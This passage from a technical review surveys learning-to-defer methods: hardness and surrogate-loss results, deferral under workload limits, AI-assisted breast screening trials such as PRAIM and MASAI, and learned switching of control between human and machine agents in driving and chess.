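Consistency assumes that training can choose any function. Real models come from a limited family, and the simplest are linear models, which separate one decision from the other with a straight boundary. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied a linear model combined with a linear deferral rule. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors on the data, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems thought to be intractable. By contrast, an efficient algorithm can find a single linear classifier that makes no errors when one exists.

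The proof turns a known hard problem, learning the region where two half-spaces overlap, into a deferral problem with a person who always answers "no". It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good results on ordinary data. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the task as an integer program, which finds the exact optimum on the training data but becomes slow on large datasets. On 1,000 simulated cases where the lowest achievable error was about 7.5%, the program had an error of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

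For larger problems they proposed a new surrogate, which applies the logarithm to a sum:

−2 log(output for the right label + [1 if the person is right, otherwise 0] × output for "defer").

When the person is right, the system can keep this loss low by either answering correctly or deferring, whereas the 2020 loss penalises it unless it does both. If the family contains a pair that makes no errors, minimising the new loss finds such a pair. The hardness result implies that the minimum must sometimes be hard to reach. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether the loss was also consistent in the earlier sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looked for losses with both guarantees.

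Their benchmark compares all three ways of obtaining the rule. The table gives the accuracy of the model and person together, in percent, for some of the tasks.

| Task | Joint training, 2023 loss | Joint training, 2020 loss | Comparing separate confidences | Threshold on model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, zero error possible | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 79.5 | 78.5 | 62.1 | 74.7 |
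| CIFAR-10, real people | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Very noisy photographs, real people | 75.5 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Hate speech, real people | 92.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Collapsed lung on X-ray, real readers | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Airspace opacity on X-ray, real readers | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |

Joint training has a clear lead on the simulated tasks, but that lead mostly disappears with real people. On the nine tasks with human labels, the plain threshold beat the 2023 loss on five, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 points. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of confidences first. On these figures, the threshold is worth trying even before that, because it needs hardly any data about the person. Joint training seems most useful when the model is small, training data are scarce, or the person's strengths are unusually uneven.

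Designers should check any method's effects on different groups as well as its accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points, while the moderator's gap was only 3 points. Choosing between the classifier and the moderator by comparing their confidences widened the gap to 44.9 points.

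### When the person has limited time

So far the arbiter could pass any number of cases to the person. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved which rule is best when the person can take only a fixed share of cases. The arbiter ranks the cases by how much the person is expected to improve on the model, then passes on those at the top until the person has taken that share or is not expected to improve on the model in any remaining case.

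Here are five invented claims, again with c at 0.10.

| Claim | Model's chance (m) | Person's chance (h) | Expected gain (h − c − m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

With unlimited time, the person should take B, C and D. With time for only two, they should take B and D, for a total gain of 0.40. An arbiter that gave the person the two claims with the lowest model confidence would choose A and B and gain only 0.20, because A is hard for the person as well. The limit has the same effect as valuing the person's time more highly, since any c between 0.15 and 0.25 would also select just B and D.

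Raghu and colleagues applied a ranking like this to photographs of the retina used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, which freed doctors to look at the others. Part of the improvement came from having several doctors examine the same image, so it overstates what an arbiter could gain by choosing a single agent for each case.

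Ranking is simple when all the cases arrive together. If they arrive one at a time, a designer can use past data to set a threshold that sends about the right share to the person, but a busy morning may still create a backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for the future delays caused by a longer queue as well as the cost of asking an expert, so a case worth passing to an idle expert may not be worth passing on when others are waiting. It also proves that an arbiter that learns as it decides cases must keep collecting some expert labels even at confidence levels where the model should keep the case, because otherwise the arbiter cannot rule out that the model is worse at those levels than it appears. The number of labels needed at each level grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so going from a thousand cases to a million only about doubles it.

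The problem is harder when several people have separate limits on their workload, because the arbiter has to choose all the assignments together. Suppose analyst X would be right on claim 1 with probability 0.95 and on claim 2 with probability 0.90. Analyst Y's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, and each analyst has time for one claim. Giving claim 1 to X, who is better at it, leaves claim 2 to Y, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the claims raises this to 1.80.

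Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built such a system for fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, a second estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each alert, and a solver assigns the alerts to minimize the expected cost of errors within everyone's workload limits. With teams of nine simulated analysts, the system cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

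Alves and colleagues also object that joint training works badly when staffing changes. A jointly trained model may be poor at the cases it was meant to pass to an analyst, but the model has to decide those cases if the analyst is off sick. Their system trains the fraud model on every case and applies staffing limits only when assigning work, so a manager can change the rota without retraining anything.

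### Several experts, new experts and few labels

Adding more experts to choose from can make joint training worse. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, proved that with several experts the classifier inherently underfits, meaning that it fails to learn its own task properly, because training must also work out which expert to trust. With one expert, underfitting happens only under certain conditions. Their method, PiCCE, uses evidence in the data to pick out a reliable expert, which brings the problem close to the single-expert case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses a different defect in earlier losses for several experts, which could miss an error-free solution even when the model family contained one.

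Human labels are often the main expense. Many methods need every expert's answer to every training case, but a fraud team normally has only one analyst review each alert. Alves and colleagues need only one answer per case because they train a single model of the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on a small labelled set to predict where people would make mistakes, then used its predictions to fill in the missing labels.

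*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) extends that idea to experts not seen in training. The method uses a few past decisions from each expert to generate the missing labels, then trains a deferral model that can adapt to a new expert. Its accuracy was close to that of a system trained on all the true labels. However, the ten experts were simulated, and each was always right about a fixed set of classes. A few examples reveal much more about such an expert than about a doctor whose accuracy varies with the image, the patient and the time of day.

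*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a trained deferral rule. This technique gives a set of plausible labels and controls how often the set misses the right one. When the set leaves the answer ambiguous, the case goes to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. On two datasets with several experts, the method matched or beat trained deferral rules when labels were scarce, while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. It still needs a small assessment of each expert, which goes out of date if the expert's performance changes.

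## Dividing mammograms between AI and radiologists

Breast screening used arbiters long before it used AI. In Britain and much of Europe, two people read each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres with different rules. One arbitrates only when the readers disagree, while the other arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Germany, one suspicious reading is enough to call a consensus conference between the two original readers and a head radiologist.

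These arbiters look at the images themselves, so they also do the task. In Germany, the two agents help to judge their own disagreement. Arbitration mainly removes false alarms. In the London data, at least one of the two human readers flagged 8.7% of the women without cancer, and arbitration cut that to 3.5%. It also lowered sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, from 55.7% to 48.0%. Both sensitivity figures look low because they include cancers found up to 39 months after screening, many of which no reader could have seen at the time.

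### When one of the readers is AI

Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system in the records of 45,602 women with known outcomes. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rule required, for both the original human pairs and the new human-AI pairs. After arbitration, sensitivity was almost the same with the AI (49.2%) as without it (48.0%), and so was specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening does not recall (96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it).

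Before arbitration, however, the pairs that included AI had flagged many more of the cancers that ordinary screening missed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. An interval cancer is one found between screenings, after a clear result.

| Cancers | Total | Flagged by two humans | Left after arbitration | Flagged by human or AI | Left after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
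| Found at that screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

In the last two rows, adding the AI raised the number of flagged cancers from 51 to 124, but arbitration reduced that increase from 73 to 10.

The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls, or about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. If a delayed diagnosis is more than 25 times as bad as a needless recall, letting all those recalls stand would have been better. But this comparison is too favorable to the AI, because some of the recalls might not have found the cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place.

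The arbiters had a hard job because 8,148 of the 8,732 cases they saw involved no cancer. They could compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm's arbitrations, so arbiters may have dismissed some cancers because they saw no change. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave the arbiters no scores, so they could not tell a confident recall from a marginal one. Warren and colleagues suggest showing confidence values and telling readers how cases turned out. In *Enhancing AI Use*, people delegated better only when they had both kinds of information.

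Simulations can miss this loss at arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of Google's system and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7%. With real arbiters, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies included different groups of women, which may explain some of the gap.

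Human panels overrule correct human readers too. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a service where AI prompted an additional review after ordinary double reading. The review found 11 more cancers, four of which had already been through arbitration. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (2023), Ng, Oberije and colleagues also used AI to send extra cases to arbitration. This arrangement can catch cancers that a panel missed, but it adds to the panel's work.

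Replacing a reader with AI also adds arbitration work. In the London study, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% respectively, if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

### Software that decides who reads

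A screening service can also use software to decide who reads each mammogram. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral, in which the software handles the cases it classifies with high confidence and refers the others to radiologists. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoDoC, which chooses between a diagnostic AI and clinicians. The Swedish MASAI trial used software to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

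| Design | What the arbiter sees | Thresholds | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision referral | Mammograms, which it scores from 0 to 1 | A low one for "normal" and a high one for "suspicious" | Software beyond either threshold, radiologist between them |
| CoDoC | Only a diagnostic AI's score | Limits of a range of scores, learned from past cases | Clinicians inside the range, diagnostic AI outside it |
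| MASAI | Mammograms, which it scores from 1 to 10 | Between 9 and 10 | One radiologist for scores of 1–9, two for 10 |

Only CoDoC is a separate arbiter in the strict sense. In decision referral, the arbitrating software is also one of the agents, and in MASAI, the agents are all human.

### Decision referral in simulation

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds on one set of mammograms and tested them on others. In their main configuration, 97% of cancers in the first set scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had contributed nothing to the software's development.

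| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main thresholds (97% and 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, fewer false alarms (95% and 99%) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, fewer missed cancers (99% and 95%) | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software did worse than the radiologists overall, but better on the cases where its confidence was high. Moving the thresholds changes the balance between missed cancers, false alarms and workload, so the people running a screening programme have to decide how much each matters before they set the thresholds.

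The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident call the AI made, right or wrong. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, which is why a single radiologist seems so sensitive. The results therefore don't cover cancers that both readers missed, where the London study found the AI's largest advantage.

### CoDoC

CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns from past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. For each small band of scores, it estimates what would happen if clinicians took over from the AI, and it defers when

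λ × change in sensitivity + (1 − λ) × change in specificity > 0.

The designer sets λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much sensitivity matters. CoDoC multiplies the change in sensitivity from deferring by λ and the change in specificity by 1 − λ, then adds the two. Suppose a band contains 4% of all cancers and 2% of all women without cancer, and the AI would recall everyone in it. Clinicians would recall three-quarters of the women with cancer and clear nine-tenths of the others. Deferring to them would lower sensitivity by 1 percentage point and raise specificity by 1.8. With λ at 0.5 the sum is +0.4, so CoDoC defers. With λ at 0.7 it is −0.16, so the AI's decisions stand.

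In a small sample, many thresholds fit the past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. This helped when there were few cases. With large samples, CoDoC did about as well as the method Leibig and colleagues used, which searches directly for the best thresholds.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Double reading with arbitration had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC could pass cases to that full process, one setting raised these to 68.3% and 96.9%. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, or about 14 more cancers found and 250 more false alarms. The researchers counted this as an improvement because the loss of specificity was within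 their 5-point margin, which is generous for screening because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

CoDoC also did well in a US hospital whose patients differed from those the diagnostic AI was trained on. Tuning on 40 local cases was enough for the combination to outperform both the AI alone and the clinicians alone.

The same paper includes a way to check whether a confidence score can support an arbiter. For tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then let the rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still barely improved on those two systems. If an arbiter with that advantage can't beat the better agent, a realistic one using the same score won't either.

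All these results come from clinicians' past decisions, made while reading an ordinary mix of cases. A clinician who received only the cases CoDoC deferred would see a different mix and might read each case differently.

### PRAIM, with radiologists free to disagree

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, used decision referral at 12 German screening sites. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, from the German company Vara, tagged about 57% of examinations as normal. It applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist read one of these as normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The software made no final decisions. Two radiologists still read every examination, and either could reject the software's advice.

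After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the software and 5.7 when neither did, a 17.6% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters a great deal because the radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination after seeing whether it was tagged "normal". Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Without the adjustment, the detection rates were close, at 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the tag and for which radiologists read the case, and several alternative analyses gave similar results. The correction is reasonable, but a result that depends on it this heavily is weaker evidence than a randomised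 trial.

When radiologists and the software disagreed, recalls prompted by its safety-net alerts found cancer far more often than recalls made despite its "normal" tag. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 2.7 recalls. They also recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because those alerts had not led to further tests.

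Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the "normal" tags had been final. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have had less than half as much reading to do. These estimates assume that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as before, although cancer would be more than twice as common among them.

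The tags may have changed how radiologists read mammograms. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for untagged ones and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. Normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and PRAIM could not separate that from the effect of knowing the tag because it had no reading times for the comparison group.

It is also uncertain how much the extra detection helped. About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. The 2025 paper had no figures for interval cancers, which would help show whether screening was catching dangerous tumours sooner.

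### MASAI, the randomised trial

The MASAI trial does have those figures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 Swedish women. The trial randomly assigned them to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI, so radiologists could not choose each woman's group. In the AI group, radiologists saw a risk score for every examination, and marks on suspicious areas if the score was 8 to 10.

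| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, which also reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

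The trial's main outcome, the interval cancer rate, was 0.88 times as high with AI as with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's aim. It did not establish a reduction, although the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would rise even if the extra cancers found were harmless. If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers but still had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening.

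Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.70 for that fall, and even the upper end is half the number of extra cancers. Many of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. The expert panel argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but cancer rates at later screenings would be a better test of the benefit.

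MASAI is the strongest evidence available for a screening service deciding whether to adopt the whole package. It is less informative about the arbiter, because the software both chose the number of readers and helped those readers find cancers. The software's marks might account for most of the extra detection, while the allocation saved most of the work. Radiologists might also have read less carefully when they saw a low score and searched harder when they saw a 10. Separating these effects would take a trial in which the software allocates every examination by the same rule, but only some radiologists, chosen at random, see the score and the marks.

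## Learning when to switch control during a task

In driving or chess, each action helps determine the situation in which the next agent acts, so an arbiter that picks the better agent for each step separately can do badly over the whole task. Deciding whether to send a mammogram to a radiologist is different, because the decision has no effect on the next woman's images.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) had two chess programs play as a team. Maia imitates strong amateur players, and Leela learned by playing against itself. When they preferred different moves, a manager chose between them. Playing alone against a third program, Maia averaged 0.40 points per game and Leela 0.35, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With a stronger chess engine as manager, the team scored 0.478. Letting that engine search more deeply raised the team's score to 0.501 at most,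 although the engine would have scored 0.942 alone.

Another manager started with no knowledge of chess and was given only the board position, not the two proposed moves. It learned by trial and error from the results of the team's games, and it scored 0.544. This training taught it how games went when Maia and Leela finished them. The engine had instead rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could pick a move that suits an expert but leaves Maia or Leela in a position they play badly.

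An approximation of a perfect arbiter, which played out both moves against a copy of the opponent before choosing, reached 0.799. The trained manager therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain. The approximation used the weaker player sparingly, which suggests that a few decisions matter a great deal and are hard to find. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither the engine nor the trained manager did better than Leela alone.

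### Planning several steps ahead

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the penalty for each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A solution is a policy, or rule for choosing an action in every state, that minimizes the expected total penalty.

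Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, split each step of this process into two layers. In the switching layer, the arbiter looks at the state and at who had control last, then picks an agent, and that agent picks an action in its own way. In the action layer, the world moves to a new state. Over L steps, the total cost is

Σ [cₑ(sₜ, aₜ) + c_c(dₜ) + cₓ(dₜ, dₜ₋₁)],

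where s is the state, a the action and d the agent in control. The environment cost cₑ covers what happens in the world, such as driving onto grass. The control cost c_c is the price of using an agent, such as a driver's effort, and cₓ is the switching cost.

The arbiter finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Let Vₜ(s, d) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, if the state is s and agent d had control before. After the last step V is zero. For every earlier step,

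Vₜ(s, d) = the minimum over d′ of { c_c(d′) + cₓ(d′, d) + average of [cₑ(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, d′)] },

where the average is over the actions a that agent d′ might take and the states s′ that might follow.

Suppose a drive has a clear stretch, then a foggy one, then another clear one. Agent A receives a penalty of 1 on each clear stretch and 5 in fog, while agent B receives a penalty of 2 on every stretch. The first assignment adds no penalty, and each later change of control adds x.

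| Who has control | Total cost | If x = 0.5 | If x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 4 + 2x | 5 | 7 |
| A, B, B | 5 + x | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B, B, A | 5 + x | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B, B, B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, A, A | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The three remaining plans all cost at least 8. Control should go from A to B and back to A when x is below 1, and stay with B throughout when x is above 1.

The backward calculation for x = 1.5 starts with the last stretch. That stretch costs 1 if A already has control and 2 if B does, because switching from B to A would cost 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. From the fog onward, the cost is 2 + 2 = 4 if B already has control. If A has it, switching to B costs 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, while keeping A costs 6. Starting with A therefore costs 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 in total, and starting with B costs 2 + 4 = 6. An arbiter that looked only one step ahead would start with A, because A has the lower cost on the first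 stretch, and would end up with the higher total.

The best plan also depends on who is driving at the start. If A already has control and x is 1.5, A should keep it for the first stretch, then hand over to B for the rest. If x is above 2, A should drive all the way, even through the fog. The arbiter could not make these distinctions if its rule ignored who had control last.

### Learning the agents and the world separately

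In practice, the arbiter starts without the probabilities this calculation requires, so it has to learn how each agent behaves and how the world responds while it assigns control.

A general-purpose learning algorithm would treat "give control to the human" as an action and learn what tends to happen next. Its estimates would combine the human driver's habits with the behaviour of the road, so it would have to start again with every new driver. Balazadeh and colleagues keep two sets of estimates, one for what each agent does in each state and one for how each action changes the world. Steering left moves the car left whoever is steering, so the arbiter can learn about the road from every agent's actions. When a new driver arrives, it has to learn only that driver's habits.

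The UCRL2-MC algorithm is optimistic. Before each episode, it plans as if the most favourable set of probabilities that fits the data so far were true. This leads it to try agents it has little data on, and the results then correct its estimates. This is a reasonable way to explore in a simulator, but on a real road it could mean giving control to a driver or a program in heavy traffic partly to find out how well they handle it.

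Balazadeh and colleagues measure regret, which is how much worse an arbiter does in total than one that knew all the probabilities from the start. They prove that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. If the number of steps quadruples, this limit roughly doubles, so the limit on average regret per step roughly halves. The average would not fall if the arbiter stayed stuck with the wrong agent.

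The table compares this limit with the one for UCRL2, a standard general-purpose algorithm, and omits constants, logarithms and minor terms. S is the number of states, K the number of actions, D the number of agents in a team, and T the number of steps each team takes.

| | UCRL2-MC | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| One team | LS√(KT) | LS√(DT) |
| N teams in similar surroundings | LS√(KNT) + NL√(KSDT) | NLS√(DT) |

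The separate estimates bring no advantage for a single team, and the limit is slightly worse if there are more actions than agents. The advantage comes when several teams pool what they learn about the world. With ten teams and the numbers from the driving task below (about 1,900 states, three actions and two agents), the limit for UCRL2-MC is a little under half the limit for UCRL2. These are worst-case limits, not predictions, but the simulations followed the same pattern.

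In the driving task, a car moves forward through ten rows of a three-lane road. The penalty is 2 for landing on grass, 4 for landing on a stone, and 10 for landing on another car. The machine had trained on roads that started without traffic and drove almost perfectly when traffic was light. The simulated human misjudged each obstacle by a random amount but did better than the machine in heavy traffic. With a penalty of 0.2 for each step of human control and 0.1 for each switch, the arbiter learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human on busy ones. When both penalties were zero, it used the human more often in heavy traffic.

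With one team, UCRL2-MC and UCRL2 had similar regret over 20,000 episodes. With ten teams, each with a different human, UCRL2-MC had much lower regret over 5,000 episodes. A car manufacturer that collects data from many drivers could benefit from UCRL2-MC, but someone building an arbiter for a single pair of agents has less reason to prefer it.

### A manager that steps in only when a limit is broken

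The arbiter in the two-layer model chooses an agent at every step. The manager in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) also does this, and is penalized for switching too often. In another grid-world version, *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023), the manager does not see the agents' individual moves and learns only from where they end up, so it can handle agents that cover different distances in one turn.

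Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, let the chosen agent continue until it breaks a limit, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from another car. The manager then chooses again and may keep the same agent. It doesn't observe what happens between these points, or what the agents are trying to achieve. The backward reasoning still applies, but each step now lasts from one broken limit to the next. At the end of each trip, the manager receives a reward for reaching the goal, minus penalties weighted 75 for a collision, 20 for driving too close and 5 for speeding.

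This design needs less information, interrupts the agents less, and gives the manager fewer situations to learn about. However, the manager can act only after something has started to go wrong, and Fuchs and colleagues point out that the missed chance to brake may come well before the crash.

The simulated cars could reach 9.5 metres per second and brake at 1.8 metres per second squared, so at full speed they needed about 25 metres to stop. The drivers' minimum safe distance was only 10 metres, and the manager used similar limits, so a new driver might take over too late to stop. Cars turning left were limited to 3.5 metres per second and needed less than 4 metres to stop. A designer would have to check each limit against the time the other agent needs to correct the mistake.

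The simulated cars had to cross a junction without traffic lights while avoiding two other vehicles. Fuchs and colleagues gave the drivers different weaknesses. For example, a "human" driver might see poorly outside the headlights at night, while an "AI" driver might overlook cars of a certain colour. Each test had 250 trips.

When one driver made no sensing errors, the manager learned to rely on that driver and roughly matched their score. In one of these teams, the human noticed no other vehicles, and the manager did as well as the AI alone. Little gain was possible in these teams because the other driver could add almost nothing.

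The largest gains came when the drivers had different flaws, with a human who saw poorly at night and an AI that missed some colours. The paper's abstract and detailed results differ on the best result. The abstract gives it as about 187% of the better driver's score, or nearly double. In the detailed results, the managed team's success rate on left turns was more than 175% higher than the better driver's, or nearly triple, and 187% higher than with a manager that chose at random. On right turns, it was 54% higher than the better driver's and 110% higher than with the random manager.

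Whichever figure is right, even the better driver must have performed poorly alone. No team can complete more than 100% of its trips, so a 175% rise is possible only if the better driver completed at most 36% alone. Gains this large are unlikely with two competent drivers.

### When neither agent will take the best route

In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), agents cross a grid with dangerous cells, and each agent has its own safety distance from those cells. The manager has a separate safety distance and intervenes when an agent gets closer than that to a dangerous cell. The score is the number of steps plus the number of interventions, and lower is better. The grids were small enough to calculate the best possible score.

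Most teams came close to the best score, and many matched it. The main exception was in a maze with a short route past a dangerous cell. With the safety distance set at 0, the best score was 14, but teams of two cautious agents scored 17, because neither agent would take the short route and the manager can only choose between its agents' actions.

Switching sometimes hurt performance too. On another grid, with a safety distance of 1, pairs that included an agent with no fear of danger scored about 9.5, while pairs of more careful agents got the best score, 8. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that a change of control sometimes left an agent in a part of the grid it had rarely visited in training, where it wandered before finding its way. An agent may therefore do worse after a handover than one would expect from its record working alone, because it would seldom have reached the same position by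 itself.

### Training the machine for the steps it will get

In all these designs, the arbiter works with agents that have already learned to do the whole task alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) instead trained the machine and the switching rule together, so the machine could specialise in the steps it would be assigned. For one-off decisions, training a model and a deferral rule together likewise lets the model specialise in the cases it will handle.

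The machine and the switching rule first learn from recordings of the human driving alone, which puts nobody at risk. They then learn while the human and machine drive together, because switching may change the human's behaviour in ways the recordings can't show.

Straitouri and colleagues tried this in three versions of the three-lane road. In one, the human overlooked cars and the machine overlooked grass. The machine had control about 45% of the time, and together they incurred lower penalties than either did alone. In another, the human wanted to stay in charge, so every step of machine control carried an extra penalty. The machine then had control only about 25% of the time, mostly to get the car out of danger.

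In the third version, the human never noticed grass and also failed to notice cars at the moment of taking over. Joint training did better here than a switching rule that used a fixed machine, which had learned to drive alone, although the two had performed about equally in the earlier versions. In one example, the fixed machine could not detect a stone ahead, so the rule handed control to the human, who then failed to notice a car. The jointly trained machine kept control and avoided the situation.

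This is good evidence that a machine should train with the handovers it will face, at least if handovers make people perform worse. But the second stage took 100,000 to 200,000 simulated episodes of 20 steps each, far more than any real driver could provide. A designer would need either a method that requires far fewer episodes or a simulation that reproduces the mistakes a real driver would make.

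### People who tire and errors that come in clusters

Most of these models assume that each agent behaves the same way whenever it is in the same state. Balazadeh and colleagues note that their proofs still hold if behaviour also depends on who had control one step earlier, which would cover a driver who is clumsy just after taking over. The arbiter would then need more data, because it would have to estimate each agent's behaviour separately for when it has just taken over and when it already had control. This adjustment does not cover slower changes such as fatigue.

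Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include in the state the number of cases a person has already handled. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. Fatigue turns even the assignment of separate images into a sequential problem, because giving a radiologist one case now leaves them more tired for a harder one later.

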